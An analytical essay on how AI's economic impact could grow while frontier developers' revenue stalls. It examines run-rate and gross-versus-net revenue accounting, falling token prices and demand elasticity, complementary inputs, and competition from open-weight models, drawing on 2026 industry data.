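# How AI could become transformative while its developers earn little

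## What developer revenue measures and how it is linked to capability

OpenAI ended November 2026 with sales running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relayed these figures from a Wall Street Journal report that cites anonymous sources. AI models kept improving over the same months, with OpenAI releasing GPT-6.2 and Google releasing Neon. The Journal attributed part of the stall to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked, though one of them found that it excelled in a few areas.

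Progress in AI therefore does not guarantee higher sales for any one developer. Many observers treat developers' sales as a sign of how capable AI has become, so it matters how far sales and capability could diverge across the whole industry. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, treats revenue as a practical gauge of how useful the models are.

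Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Decoupling means that AI's capability and economic effect grow strongly while frontier developers' revenue does not. By You and Bye's count, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between January and August 2026, so two months of flat revenue at OpenAI fall well short of decoupling.

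### How frontier developers earn money

Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and developers usually charge by the token. Developers first train a model and then run it to produce answers, which is called inference. Customers pay for inference, directly or indirectly, and developers must cover the cost of training from what they earn on inference or from investors' money.

The simplest arrangement is metered access, in which a customer's software sends text to the model and the developer charges for the text the model reads and writes. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, lists prices for three of Anthropic's Claude models: $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for Sonnet 5.5, $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, and $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. If a coding agent reads 3 million tokens of a customer's files and writes 200,000 tokens of code and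 notes, the job costs $8 on Sonnet, $16 on Opus and $40 on Fable, before any discounts. The price doesn't depend on how much the customer gains, so the bill is the same whether the result saves an afternoon or a month.

Subscriptions cut the link in another way, by charging a fixed fee for a capped amount of use. Anthropic charges individuals $20 a month for its basic paid plan and $100 or $200 for plans with higher limits. In the first nine months of 2026, metered use brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other 21%. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over a year supplied 74% of the total, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

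OpenAI has a larger consumer business, though Sacra estimates that business customers provide more than half of its revenue too. Advertising in ChatGPT was also bringing in $1 billion a year by August 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. This revenue comes from advertisers, who pay for the attention of people using the model for free.

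Developers also sell through cloud partners, which keep a share of the revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, sell Anthropic's models to their own business customers, who can then buy Claude from a supplier they already use. How a developer records these sales makes a large difference to the revenue it reports.

A revenue target is the sales figure that a company plans for some later date. Private companies show targets to investors when they raise money, and the public mostly learns of them through leaks. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that OpenAI's target for 2030 was about $200 billion, and Fortune (2026) reported the following February that it was more than $280 billion. When a target rises by 40% in three months, a company can miss it without selling any less than before. The $685 billion figure in circulation for Anthropic's 2030 revenue is a forecast by analysts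 at Goldman Sachs, a bank that was helping to sell Anthropic's shares (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). Anthropic's own reported forecast was $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028.

### Annualized revenue and the September restatement

Most leaked sales figures are annualized revenue, also called the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The measure has no standard definition. A company may scale up a quarter, a month or a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. The usual method is to multiply one month's revenue by twelve, which analysts consider sometimes misleading, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story.

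A fast-growing company's latest month is also its largest, so its run rate, which projects that month over a full year, is far above its revenue in any year so far. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year, but by mid-August press reports put its run rate above $40 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.5 billion, or $46 billion a year, and its reported run rate in July was $65 billion. These differences don't necessarily mean that either run rate is wrong.

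A run rate also includes future spending that customers have not committed to. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $80 billion at the end of October. A month earlier, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet booked. Customers who pay by the token can stop, or move to a rival, at short notice.

OpenAI's reported run rate for September 2026 differed by about $20 billion depending on how sales were counted. On 29 September the news site Axios reported that it was nearing $70 billion, and on 8 October the Financial Times put it at almost $50 billion. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher number was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, which counts what customers pay to cloud partners. The lower number leaves those sales out.

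When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross reporting. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is called net reporting. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the choice depends on whether a company is the principal in the sale or an agent. The principal controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal.

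According to a Reuters analysis carried by KSL, Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of each dollar earned through them, and those sales made up half of its revenue in 2025. Net reporting would therefore have lowered its total by only about 8%. OpenAI's two figures differ by much more, nearly 30% of the larger one. One likely reason is a change in its contract with Microsoft. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, reports that around April OpenAI stopped receiving revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models to customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Those customers can keep using and paying for OpenAI's models without adding to OpenAI's sales.

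Accounting may not fully explain the difference. Reports disagree about where the $70 billion came from. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors, a source told CNN that it had not come from OpenAI, and The Information traced it to one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief said that the run rate had grown 70% from the end of June to the end of September. The growth rates fit the lower figure. According to Sacra, the run rate rose 35% between the end of June and mid-August, when it passed $40 billion. That implies about $30 billion at the end of June, and 70% growth from there gives about $50 billion. Mistakenly applying the 70% to the August figure would give about $70 billion, but this explanation is conjecture based on the arithmetic, and the published reports do not settle the matter. OpenAI also told investors in October that it expected a run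 rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, so the same number was reported with two meanings.

### Revenue, gross margin and profit

Revenue is what customers pay. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving them, which for a model developer is largely the cost of inference. Profit is what remains after all other costs, including training, research and salaries. The three can move in different directions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI raised its revenue forecasts early in 2026 even though inference had cost more than planned, leaving its adjusted gross margin at 33% against a target of 46%.

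Profit is the least informative of the three measures here. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Hardly any of that loss was cash leaving the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over the half-year. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. As investors valued the shares more highly, the notes also rose in value, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record that increase as a loss. The operating loss, which excludes such revaluations, was $1.3 billion over the first nine months, on revenue of $33.2 billion.

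### From the gains of AI to developer revenue

Between what AI does for the economy and what frontier developers book as sales lie several steps, and money can go elsewhere at each of them. A simple product keeps track of the steps:

R = V × p × m × s

R is the combined yearly revenue of all frontier developers. V is the yearly gain from AI in time saved, costs avoided, new products and better decisions, measured in money. p is the share of that gain that users pay for. m is the share of those payments that goes to model services rather than to the software, support and advice sold around them. s is the frontier developers' share of spending on model services.

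In a hypothetical case, a law firm uses a contract-drafting tool that saves it $1,000 a month and costs $100 a month, so p is 10%. The tool's maker spends $40 of the $100 on running models, so m is 40%. Half of the $40 goes to a frontier developer and half to a company that runs a free model on its own machines, so s is 50%. The frontier developer therefore receives $20 of the $1,000 gain.

The same sum works for a whole economy. The numbers in this table are invented too.

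| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from AI (V) | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Users pay for (p) | 10%, or $1 trillion | 5%, or $500 billion |
| Spent on model services (m) | 40%, or $400 billion | 20%, or $100 billion |
| Frontier developers' revenue (s, then R) | 50%, or $200 billion | 20%, or $20 billion |

AI adds the same amount to the economy in Case B as in Case A, but developers earn a tenth as much. The tenfold difference comes from multiplying three smaller changes: p and m each halve, and s falls by a factor of 2.5. For comparison, You and Bye put the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026. Developers earn nearly twice that in Case A and less than a fifth of it in Case B, even though AI yields gains worth almost a tenth of today's global output in both cases.

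If V doubles in a year, R stays level when the product of p, m and s halves. Decoupling occurs when a pattern like this continues for several years.

The formula is true by definition, so predicting R requires evidence about how its factors change. The factors are also linked, so a price cut that lowers p may bring in so many new uses that V rises by more. Advertising fits the formula only if advertisers count as users, since they gain from the ads and pay for them. Sales through partners must be counted consistently, because gross reporting includes the cloud provider's cut in s and net reporting excludes it. R covers all frontier developers together, so if OpenAI's customers leave for Anthropic, OpenAI's revenue falls but R may not change.

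Each way developers could end up earning little lowers one or more factors in the product. Falling prices mainly lower p, because users get the same gain for less money, but they lower m when an application maker pays less for tokens and keeps its own prices up. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and then run or sell access to on suitable hardware, lower s by drawing spending away from frontier developers. They also push prices down through competition. Applications and large platforms between the developer and the user lower m. Users who keep most of the gain lower p. A government lowers s if it takes over models or builds its own, and lowers p if it dictates what developers may charge.

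Compute owners are the companies that make AI chips or own the data centers where models run. When they sell model services themselves and keep the payment, s falls. When a developer rents their machines, R does not change, but the rent reduces the developer's gross margin and profit. A developer with very large sales may therefore keep little of that revenue.

The remaining term, V, is the gain that AI actually yields in a given year, rather than the gain that existing models could yield. A developer may hold back its best model, and customers may take years to rebuild their work around a model they can already buy. In both cases V is low relative to what the models could do, so revenue is also low, even if p, m and s are all high.

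## Falling prices and the demand for AI services

When a developer charges by the token, its revenue is the price per token times the number of tokens it sells. A price cut raises the number sold, so revenue can rise or fall. Between August and October 2026, businesses on one large American payments platform bought many more tokens at much lower prices and spent almost the same amount as before. If that pattern continued across the industry for several years, it would amount to decoupling.

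### Price elasticity and the Jevons paradox

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. A price cut can increase use while reducing revenue, because revenue rises only when the elasticity is above one. Suppose a developer sells a billion tokens at $1 per million, which earns it $1,000, and then halves the price. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy about 1.4 billion tokens and revenue drops to about $707. With an elasticity of 1, they buy 2 billion and revenue stays at $1,000. With an elasticity of 2, they buy 4 billion and revenue doubles.

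If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, cutting the price to a fraction k of its old level multiplies revenue by k^(1 − ε). Even large price cuts therefore change revenue little when the elasticity is near one. A 13-fold fall in price would lower revenue by about 23% at an elasticity of 0.9 and raise it by about 29% at 1.1.

People who expect AI revenue to keep growing often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after James Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for each task. Fortune (2026) reported in June that one economist had used the same idea to explain why spending on AI kept rising although the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023.

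Jevons's argument also depends on elasticity. An engine that needs half as much coal makes steam power cheaper, but total coal use rises only if customers then want more than twice as much steam power. In the AI version, computing power takes the place of coal and tokens take the place of steam power. If token prices follow the cost of computing, spending on tokens and the use of computing power both rise only if elasticity is above one. Growth in token use doesn't show that this condition is met, because people usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Phillips (2026) argues in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that investors who cite Jevons are right about token use, but that dollars are what matter to them, and growth in spending has slowed sharply.

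Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, contrasts lighting, whose use rose 25,000-fold while revenue stayed flat as a share of the economy, with copper, on which total spending grew. Cheap artificial light changed daily life, but lighting companies' sales would have been a poor guide to how much.

### How fast prices are falling

"The price of AI" can mean the cost of a fixed level of ability, the list price of a particular model, or the average customers pay per token. These prices have changed at very different rates.

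The cost of a fixed level of ability has fallen fastest. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost has fallen faster on some tests. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of matching the best performance available in 2023 fell roughly 1,000-fold. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, a developer that sold only one fixed level of ability would have to sell about 13 times as much each year to keep its revenue steady.

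List prices for a given model used to be far steadier. Demirer and colleagues found that in 2025 closed models (those that only their developer and its partners can sell) usually kept their launch price for as long as they were sold, and new versions often cost about the same as the old ones. Prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models, weighted by use, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models.

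On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. It cut the mid-range Terra by 20%, to $2 and $12, and left the flagship, Sol, unchanged. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to greater efficiency, including work by Sol itself that lowered the cost of serving that model by 20%. It also puts Luna's cost per task at about 6% of what comparable performance cost a year earlier, which would be a 17-fold fall, roughly in line with Epoch's trend. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions another reason, that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

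More cuts followed at both companies. When the software developer Simon Willison compared prices later in the year, GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, about a tenth of what its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, had cost before 30 July. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 cost the same as GPT-6 Luna. Google, however, had scheduled two of its Gemini 4 models to double in price on 1 December.

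The average price customers pay depends on which models they choose as well as on list prices. Two public indexes estimate this average. The data company Silicon Data publishes a volume-weighted average, which peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May 2026 and had fallen 54%, to less than $1, by late October. Ramp, which manages card payments and other spending for businesses, tracks what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Its index was down 48% from a peak of $1.22 in late February, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). The decline was uneven between the two developers. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's effective price had fallen 38% since 1 August, to 48 cents.

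The name of Silicon Data's LLM Token Expenditure Index is misleading. In June, Fortune interpreted a doubling of the index since late 2025 as a doubling of total spending. If the index is an average price, as Phillips describes it, the average price paid doubled in about half a year and later fell back to roughly where it started. The rise would probably be due to customers moving to more expensive models.

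An index of this kind can also fall without any price cut. AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, reread much of the same text at each step. Developers store that text and charge up to 90% less for reading it again. Suppose new tokens cost $2 per million and stored ones $0.20. If stored tokens rise from half of all tokens used to four fifths, the average price drops from $1.10 to $0.56. Much of the extra use in that case is rereading, so the growth in tokens overstates the growth in work done.

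A token price index can also miss a fall in the cost of AI work. If a new model charges the old price per token but needs half as many tokens for a task, the task costs half as much. Google says that Argon, one of its two equally priced Gemini models, uses fewer tokens per turn than the other. The ideal way to learn how revenue responds to cheaper AI would be to measure the price and number of finished tasks, but nobody publishes those figures for the whole market.

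Subscriptions reduce the effect of falling prices on revenue. When OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra, it kept its subscription prices the same and let subscribers use those models more within their existing limits.

### Rising use and flat spending

Ramp's economists were the first to notice that spending on AI had stopped rising with use. In its September letter, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Ramp wrote that volume had so far made up for lower prices but might not be large enough to keep doing so. The following month, its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that token use had risen in August and September while token spending stayed flat, the first time this had happened in Ramp's data.

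October was only slightly better for developers. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that businesses' AI spending rose 1.65% to a new peak. Spending on OpenAI's tokens rose 2.1%, and spending on Anthropic's rose 0.5%. The average price per token fell 21% over the latest month. If the price and spending figures cover the same weeks, businesses bought over 25% more tokens for only slightly more money.

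Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account, show the same pattern into November. In the four weeks to mid-November, paid token use grew 39% while spending barely changed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Spending had grown quickly until then, and in the week of 16 November it was 7.6 times as high as in the week of 5 January.

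The longer record therefore looks much better for developers than the last few months do. Tunguz finds that businesses on Ramp's platform bought 85 times as many tokens in November 2026 as in January 2025 and spent 29 times as much. Although spending grew much less than use, a 29-fold rise in 22 months is still good for developers.

A pause could have ordinary causes. Many engineers take August off, as Ramp pointed out, and its estimates are volatile for the heaviest spenders, the 1% of businesses on its platform who supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn there. Kharazian told Phillips in late November that the most advanced users were slowing their spending fastest, because they now use a fairly cheap model for much of their work. Yet spending at the median firm in the top 1% had still been rising in October, when it reached $10,200 per employee, 9% more than in September.

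Ramp's corporate card data also leave out large contracts signed directly with developers and purchases made through cloud providers, which matter a great deal to Anthropic. Anthropic's reported run rate kept climbing between July and October, which is hard to reconcile with flat spending across the whole market. Spending by Ramp's customers may have stalled while other customers' spending kept growing, or Anthropic's newer revenue may come through channels that Ramp's data don't cover.

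### Estimates of the elasticity

Tunguz calculates that a 1% fall in price came with 4.3% more token use on Ramp and 6.8% more on OpenRouter. Elasticities that high would let developers raise revenue enormously by cutting prices, but these figures overstate the effect of price. Models improved and companies tried AI for the first time over the same period, so use would have grown at the old prices too. The same objection applies to Tunguz's point about Anthropic, whose quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% when Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the cost of a task in November 2025. Some customers presumably bought more because the new model worked better.

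Measures of this kind also swing widely. EconoTimes reports one for OpenRouter that fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.2 in the fourth. Demand was probably growing quickly for reasons other than price in the spring and more slowly in the autumn, since buyers' sensitivity to price is unlikely to have changed that much in half a year.

The same reasoning makes the months of flat spending look worse for developers. When spending is flat, use has risen just enough to offset the fall in price, so the ratio between the two changes is about one. Some of the new use would have come without the price cuts, which implies an elasticity below one over those months. But this is a short period, and customers may take much longer to respond to a price cut.

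Demirer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price on token use. They collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter's public pages for 2025, along with each model's response times and other characteristics, and estimated how token use varied with price after controlling for those characteristics. But demand also affects prices. If a company raises its price when it is running out of capacity, high prices will coincide with heavy use, and buyers will seem less sensitive to price than they are.

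Their most credible estimate partly avoids this problem by comparing companies that sell the same model. When one company changes its price from one day to the next and another does not, improvements to the model cannot explain why customers switch between them. The resulting elasticity was just above one. They call the estimate preliminary and say they could not fully remove the effect of demand on prices. It also rests largely on open-weight models, since most closed models have only one seller.

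If a single seller faces a price elasticity just above one, the elasticity for the whole market is lower. For example, if ten companies each sell 100 units of the same model at $1 and one of them cuts its price by 10%, it might sell 111 units. Of the 11 extra units, 4 are new use and 7 are units that customers would otherwise have bought from the other nine companies. The company takes in $99.90, almost the same as before, so the elasticity it faces is about one. If all ten companies cut their prices by 10%, no customer has a reason to switch. Each company then sells 104 units and takes in $93.60, so the market's revenue falls by 6.4%.

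This gap also explains why developers might keep cutting prices even though doing so lowers their combined earnings. If customers switched a little more readily than in the example, the first company to cut its price would earn more, and the others would have to follow or lose business. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a short-run Jevons effect is unlikely for the market as a whole.

This estimate could be too low for the long run, however. When tokens get cheaper, a software company might take a year or two to build features that would have been too expensive before, and day-to-day data wouldn't capture that response at all.

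A larger price change came in the summer of 2026, when Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August. OpenAI also cut its own prices from 30 July, bringing the total discount to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that average daily use during the promotion rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra compared with the weeks before it. Use of Sol, which had launched on the same day as the other two and whose price did not change, rose only 11%.

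When the price fell to a tenth, use rose to 13.8 times its earlier level, so spending on the model rose by only 38%. This was one of the largest jumps in use that a price cut has produced in this market. The implied elasticity is the logarithm of 13.8 divided by the logarithm of 10, or about 1.14. Spending on Terra rose more, to 2.24 times its earlier level, with an elasticity of about 1.9.

These figures are rough. For its first three days the promotion took only 50% off Luna, so customers paid more on average than a 90% discount implies. If they had used Luna evenly throughout the promotion, spending would have been about 2.25 times the earlier level. They probably used it less in those first days, so the true figure should lie between 1.38 and 2.25. Luna was also less than three weeks old when the promotion began, and a new model tends to gain users anyway. Over the six days after the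 promotion ended, when Luna's price on OpenRouter doubled, customers used 38% more Terra and Luna tokens per day than they had during it. Perhaps people who had tried the models at a discount then built them into their products, but the continued growth suggests that the 13.8-fold jump was not a response to price alone.

Terra and Luna's combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter also rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. About three quarters of that increase came from other developers, and most of the rest came from OpenAI's other models. Most rivals lost share but still sold more tokens than before, because the market grew.

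The effect of a price cut on developers' combined revenue depends as much on which models customers switch from as on how many customers switch. If a customer moves a million tokens of usage from a rival's model that charges $2 per million to Luna, which charges 20 cents, OpenAI gains 20 cents and the rival loses $2. A price cut can therefore increase Luna's revenue, meaning its elasticity is above one, while reducing the industry's total revenue.

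### New uses and newer models

Cheaper tokens may open up kinds of work that were never worth paying for. Ramp began breaking down AI spending by department in November and found that customer support's share of the spending it could classify had risen from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Engineering teams still accounted for 72%, but their spending had dropped from its summer high. Other departments and companies have plenty of room to spend more, since the median firm on the platform spends $16.32 per employee each month, compared with $10,200 in the top 1%. Kharazian doubts that support work can make up for slower growth in engineering, partly because cheap, fast models are well suited to answering customers' questions. Such uses would increase token use much more than revenue.

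Selling the newest models gives developers a better defense against falling prices. The price of any fixed ability collapses, but customers may want newer abilities instead. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) distinguishes that collapsing price from the cost of running the newest models, which changes separately. If customers move to each new model, and each costs about as much as the last, the average price stays level and revenue grows with volume. Demirer and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, when the average price paid per token held roughly steady through the year while older abilities became drastically cheaper. Tunguz compares this to computer processors, where ordinary chips lost value while each new generation increased the market's size in dollars.

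It has become less clear whether customers will keep moving to more capable and expensive models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 as the most capable model on the market, at about twice the price of OpenAI's Sol. A month later, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent there. Ramp concluded that Fable had reached the upper limit of what businesses would pay for better performance. One month of data is weak evidence of a limit, especially since companies need time to test a new model. By September, though, some businesses had told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the company-wide default because those models were good enough for most work.

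Some tasks need a more capable model than others. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers chose models close to the best available, whereas people who wanted translation or role-play mostly used much weaker ones. Once a model can translate a contract well, a better one adds little. OpenAI stated in July that Luna beat Fable 5 on one test of professional work at nearly 99% lower cost per task. If results like that hold up in practice, many customers will have no reason to buy the most expensive model. Still, the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 69.5% of spending on Ramp in October, up from 67.7% in September. Developers still earn most of their business revenue from their top models, and that revenue is safest where customers can tell the best model from the second best.

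### Abundant AI and scarce complements

An economy's demand for AI also depends on what else it needs for production. A drug company with unlimited AI researchers still has to run trials on patients, and a builder with unlimited AI architects still needs concrete, land and permits. Economists sometimes call such inputs complements, meaning that having much more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

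William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) describes what happens when productivity rises faster in some industries than in others. Goods become cheap where productivity rises quickly. In industries where it hardly rises, such as live music, costs keep going up, because a quartet still takes four people and their wages have to keep pace with wages elsewhere. If customers keep wanting both kinds of product, they spend a growing share of their money on the kind whose productivity has hardly risen. Farming, for example, became vastly more productive, and rich countries now spend a small part of their income on what farmers grow.

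Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth even when machines do everything else extremely well. William Nordhaus asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) whether computing was on course to cause explosive growth. His answer depended largely on whether information could replace other inputs or only complement them, and most of his tests found no sign that such growth was approaching. His data predate the current generation of AI.

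A small model shows how AI can raise output and earn less. Let A be the amount of AI work, X the amount of everything else that production needs, and Y total output:

Y = (½ · A^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ · X^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when σ is below one. With σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/X). If X is fixed at 1 and A starts at 1, output starts at 1. Under competition, each input's price equals the extra output that one more unit would add, and the input earns that price times its quantity. AI and the other input therefore each earn 0.50 at the start.

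If A increases tenfold, output rises to 2 / (0.1 + 1), or 1.82. The price of AI work falls to about a thirtieth of its old level, because additional AI adds little without more of the other input. Selling ten times the quantity at about a thirtieth of the price reduces AI's income from 0.50 to 0.17, while the scarce input's income rises from 0.50 to 1.65. If A is a hundred times its original level, output is 1.98 and AI's income is 0.02.

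In the model, the price elasticity of demand for AI equals σ divided by the other input's share of income. With σ = 0.5, this elasticity is exactly one at the start, when each input receives half of income, and it falls toward 0.5 as AI's share shrinks. Each further increase in the amount of AI therefore reduces AI revenue. A single seller could avoid this by restricting supply, but competing developers cannot unless they act together.

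The scarcity of the other input takes away AI's income and also limits what AI can achieve. Output in this example can never reach 2 unless the other input grows, however much AI the economy has. A one-time gain of 82% would be very large, but the industrial revolution set off growth that multiplied output many times. For AI to be transformative while its income dwindles in this way, the other input must keep growing. AI might help it grow, for instance by designing better machines or finding cheaper energy.

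The result depends heavily on σ. The table shows what happens when AI work increases tenfold and the rest of the example stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output (from 1) | AI's income (from 0.50) | AI's share of income (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.17 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 1.58 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 3.29 | 76% |

When AI can replace the other input, as in the last row, output grows more and AI takes most of the income. The most important part of that other input is human labor. An AI system that helps an accountant work faster still needs an accountant, so the number of accountants limits demand for such systems. If the system can do the accountant's whole job, that limit disappears, and the employer may be willing to pay for it with money that used to go to wages. Aghion, Jones and Jones allow for this too. In their model, each newly automated task adds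 to the share of income that goes to machines, which can offset the falling prices of tasks that machines already perform.

Evidence on which case applies today is indirect. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) shows that businesses' token use is steady from Monday to Friday and falls sharply at weekends. Agents that worked without people could run every day, so most business AI still seems to need someone at a desk to start the work or check it. If so, the number of desk workers still limits how much AI businesses buy. A shift toward substitution should raise weekend use, but Ramp has not seen a rise yet.

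## Competition from open-weight models

Prices also fall because some rivals publish open-weight models, which anyone can download for free. If buyers see these models as interchangeable with closed ones, sellers have to compete mainly on price, which is called commoditization. In 2026, commoditization was well under way by share of tokens, but much less so by share of spending. In August, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens passing through Vercel, which routes applications' requests to many developers' models, but accounted for only 14% of the spending (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*).

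### Price competition with a large fixed cost

Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running it grows with every token. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training, then sells 50 trillion tokens a month at $5 per million. If running the model costs $1 per million tokens, the developer takes in $250 million a month and spends $50 million of that on running the model. The remaining $200 million a month covers the cost of training in five months.

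Now a rival publishes the weights of an equally good model. Hosts, companies that run models on their own or rented machines, can sell it without having paid to train it. One host charges $4 and wins customers from the developer, another charges $3, and so on until the price is close to $1, below which they would lose money on every token. The developer has to match that price or lose its customers. Even if it keeps them all, its sales drop to $50 million a month, which leaves nothing for training. Lower prices would increase use, but selling more tokens at cost wouldn't help pay for training. In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described this kind of competition, in which two sellers of an identical product are enough to push its price down to the cost of making one more unit.

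Whether the developer makes money depends on when the rival arrives. If it arrives after four months, the developer has taken in $800 million and loses $200 million, while after eight months it has taken in $1.6 billion and made a profit of $600 million.

Rival models are rarely identical, and a developer with a better model can charge more for it. If an open-weight model sells for $1 per million tokens, and customers value the better model's advantage at $2 per million tokens, the developer can charge up to $3.

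Many companies compete to sell the same models. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for customers at the start of 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 of them selling some of the open models. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model for coding and agents, on 1 December 2026. Two days later, ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine sellers, including Amazon. The cheapest charged $0.90 per million tokens read and $2.70 per million written, 10% less than Amazon.

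### How rivals catch up, and why they give models away

Catching up is cheaper than leading, partly because of distillation, in which a company sends a leading model many tasks, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. At Anthropic's list price of $50 per million tokens written, ten billion tokens of answers from Fable 5.1 would cost $500,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. The company still needs a capable model to start from and the machines to train it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives distillation as one reason that no developer's methods stay secret for long.

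Competition affects prices faster when customers can switch models easily. On a marketplace such as OpenRouter, a software company can try a cheaper model with little extra work. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models on Vercel have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. Some of this turnover doesn't hurt developers, because customers move to a newer model from the same company. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family took business mainly from older Sonnets. They also found that about half of firms used more than one model in mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their work to a single one.

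Companies that publish weights often make their money elsewhere. Amazon rents out computing power, so cheap models that need a lot of it help its main business. Customers can run Amazon's open-weight Ergo on any suitable hardware, but Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that a mode about five times as fast as Amazon's standard service uses the company's own Trainium chips. A newcomer with few paying customers has little revenue to lose by publishing its weights, and it may gain users and a reputation.

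Governments may want models that no foreign company can withdraw. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Chinese companies lead the open-weight field. Moonshot, a Beijing company, launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, just before a Shanghai conference where President Xi Jinping was expected to set out the country's AI priorities (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)). The timing fits a national strategy, but it is weak evidence that the Chinese government directed or paid for the release.

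An owner that profits from cloud services, or a state that wants independence, doesn't have to recover training costs from token sales. It can keep supplying free models as long as it is willing to pay for them.

### Usage and prices since 2025

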